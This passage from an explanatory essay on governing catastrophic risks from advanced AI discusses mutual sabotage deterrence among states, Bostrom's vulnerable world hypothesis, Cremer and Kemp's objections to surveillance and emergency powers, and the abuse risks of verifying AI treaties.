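Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce these dangers by making clear which projects would provoke an attack, building large data centres away from cities, and letting others inspect them. These measures would bring their strategy closer to a treaty, with sabotage as the punishment for breaking it. Sabotage may be most useful in this role, since resuming the race would be a poor punishment that endangers everyone. But sabotage deters only governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it, and Trump's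 remarks suggest that his government might not.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Treaties between a few governments may be useless if the dangerous technology becomes cheap. Bostrom considered this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been useful or a mixture of good and bad, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't undo an invention or know in advance what the next one will be.

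To show what a black ball could be like, Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly ban glass, metal and batteries, and someone would eventually want to destroy a city. Humanity survived the discovery of nuclear energy partly because real bombs need rare materials and large factories.

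The hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called its "semi-anarchic default condition". He counted an event as devastation if it was at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's output lasting over a decade. In the default condition:

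- governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns
- no effective global authority can solve collective-action problems between countries
- people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If nuclear bombs were easy to make, societies would need far better policing. Bostrom described an extreme version, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officials intervene if someone seems to be making a weapon. Surveillance of individuals would do little about a weapon that lets a country safely destroy its rivals by striking first, or about a technology that tempts millions of people to do a little harm each, as with emissions. Technologies like these would require effective global government instead.

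Advanced AI is still easier to monitor than the glass and metal, because training the most powerful models takes huge data centres. Inspectors can watch buildings and chips instead of people. If training becomes cheap enough to do at home, or somebody steals and publishes a dangerous model, inspecting data centres will no longer be enough.

Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis was false. He also said that the hypothesis gives one reason to favour stronger policing and global government, but that this reason might not outweigh their dangers. A surveillance system could keep a tyrant in power, and people would have nowhere to escape to if a world government went wrong. His 2002 paper had listed a repressive global regime as a possible existential catastrophe.

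### The danger of the remedy

*Democratising Risk*, by the risk researchers Cremer and Kemp (2024), argues that such proposals are dangerous even when well intended. They argue that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance system, and that people will accept more extreme emergency powers the bigger a threat seems. The United States, for example, passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear war also led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

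Emergency powers don't always make people safer, either. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. This correlation may arise because badly run governments both rely more on emergency powers and handle disasters poorly, but it doesn't support the idea that such powers save lives.

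Cremer and Kemp's other objection is that the study of existential risk has relied heavily on the moral views of a small, unrepresentative group with wealthy backers. Some people would accept constant surveillance to avoid extinction and others would be appalled, so experts shouldn't decide for everyone that the trade is acceptable. They also think writers such as Bostrom treat new technology as nearly unstoppable and so dismiss bans and moratoria too quickly. They cite as a counterexample the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research.

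Suppose a world authority would cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 20 to 5 percent, but had a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The authority would be worth creating only if the tyranny were less than one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. Experts can argue about the percentages, but they have no special knowledge of how bad a tyranny would be compared with a catastrophe. Bostrom's qualifications leave room for this objection, since he didn't say that the trade was worth making, but they don't cover who should make it.

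The objection is much weaker against a treaty that covers a few hundred data centres. Its inspectors don't need to watch anyone's home, and elected legislatures can vote on the treaty before it takes effect. But Baker and colleagues warn that methods for verifying AI agreements need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. For example, a government with the power to switch off chips to enforce a treaty could also use it on its opponents' chips.

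Legislators could give these powers an expiry date, but that would offer only modest protection. Congress put expiry dates on several parts of the Patriot Act, then kept renewing some of them until 2020. When a treaty between rivals has an expiry date, each side also knows when the other will be free to race again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.
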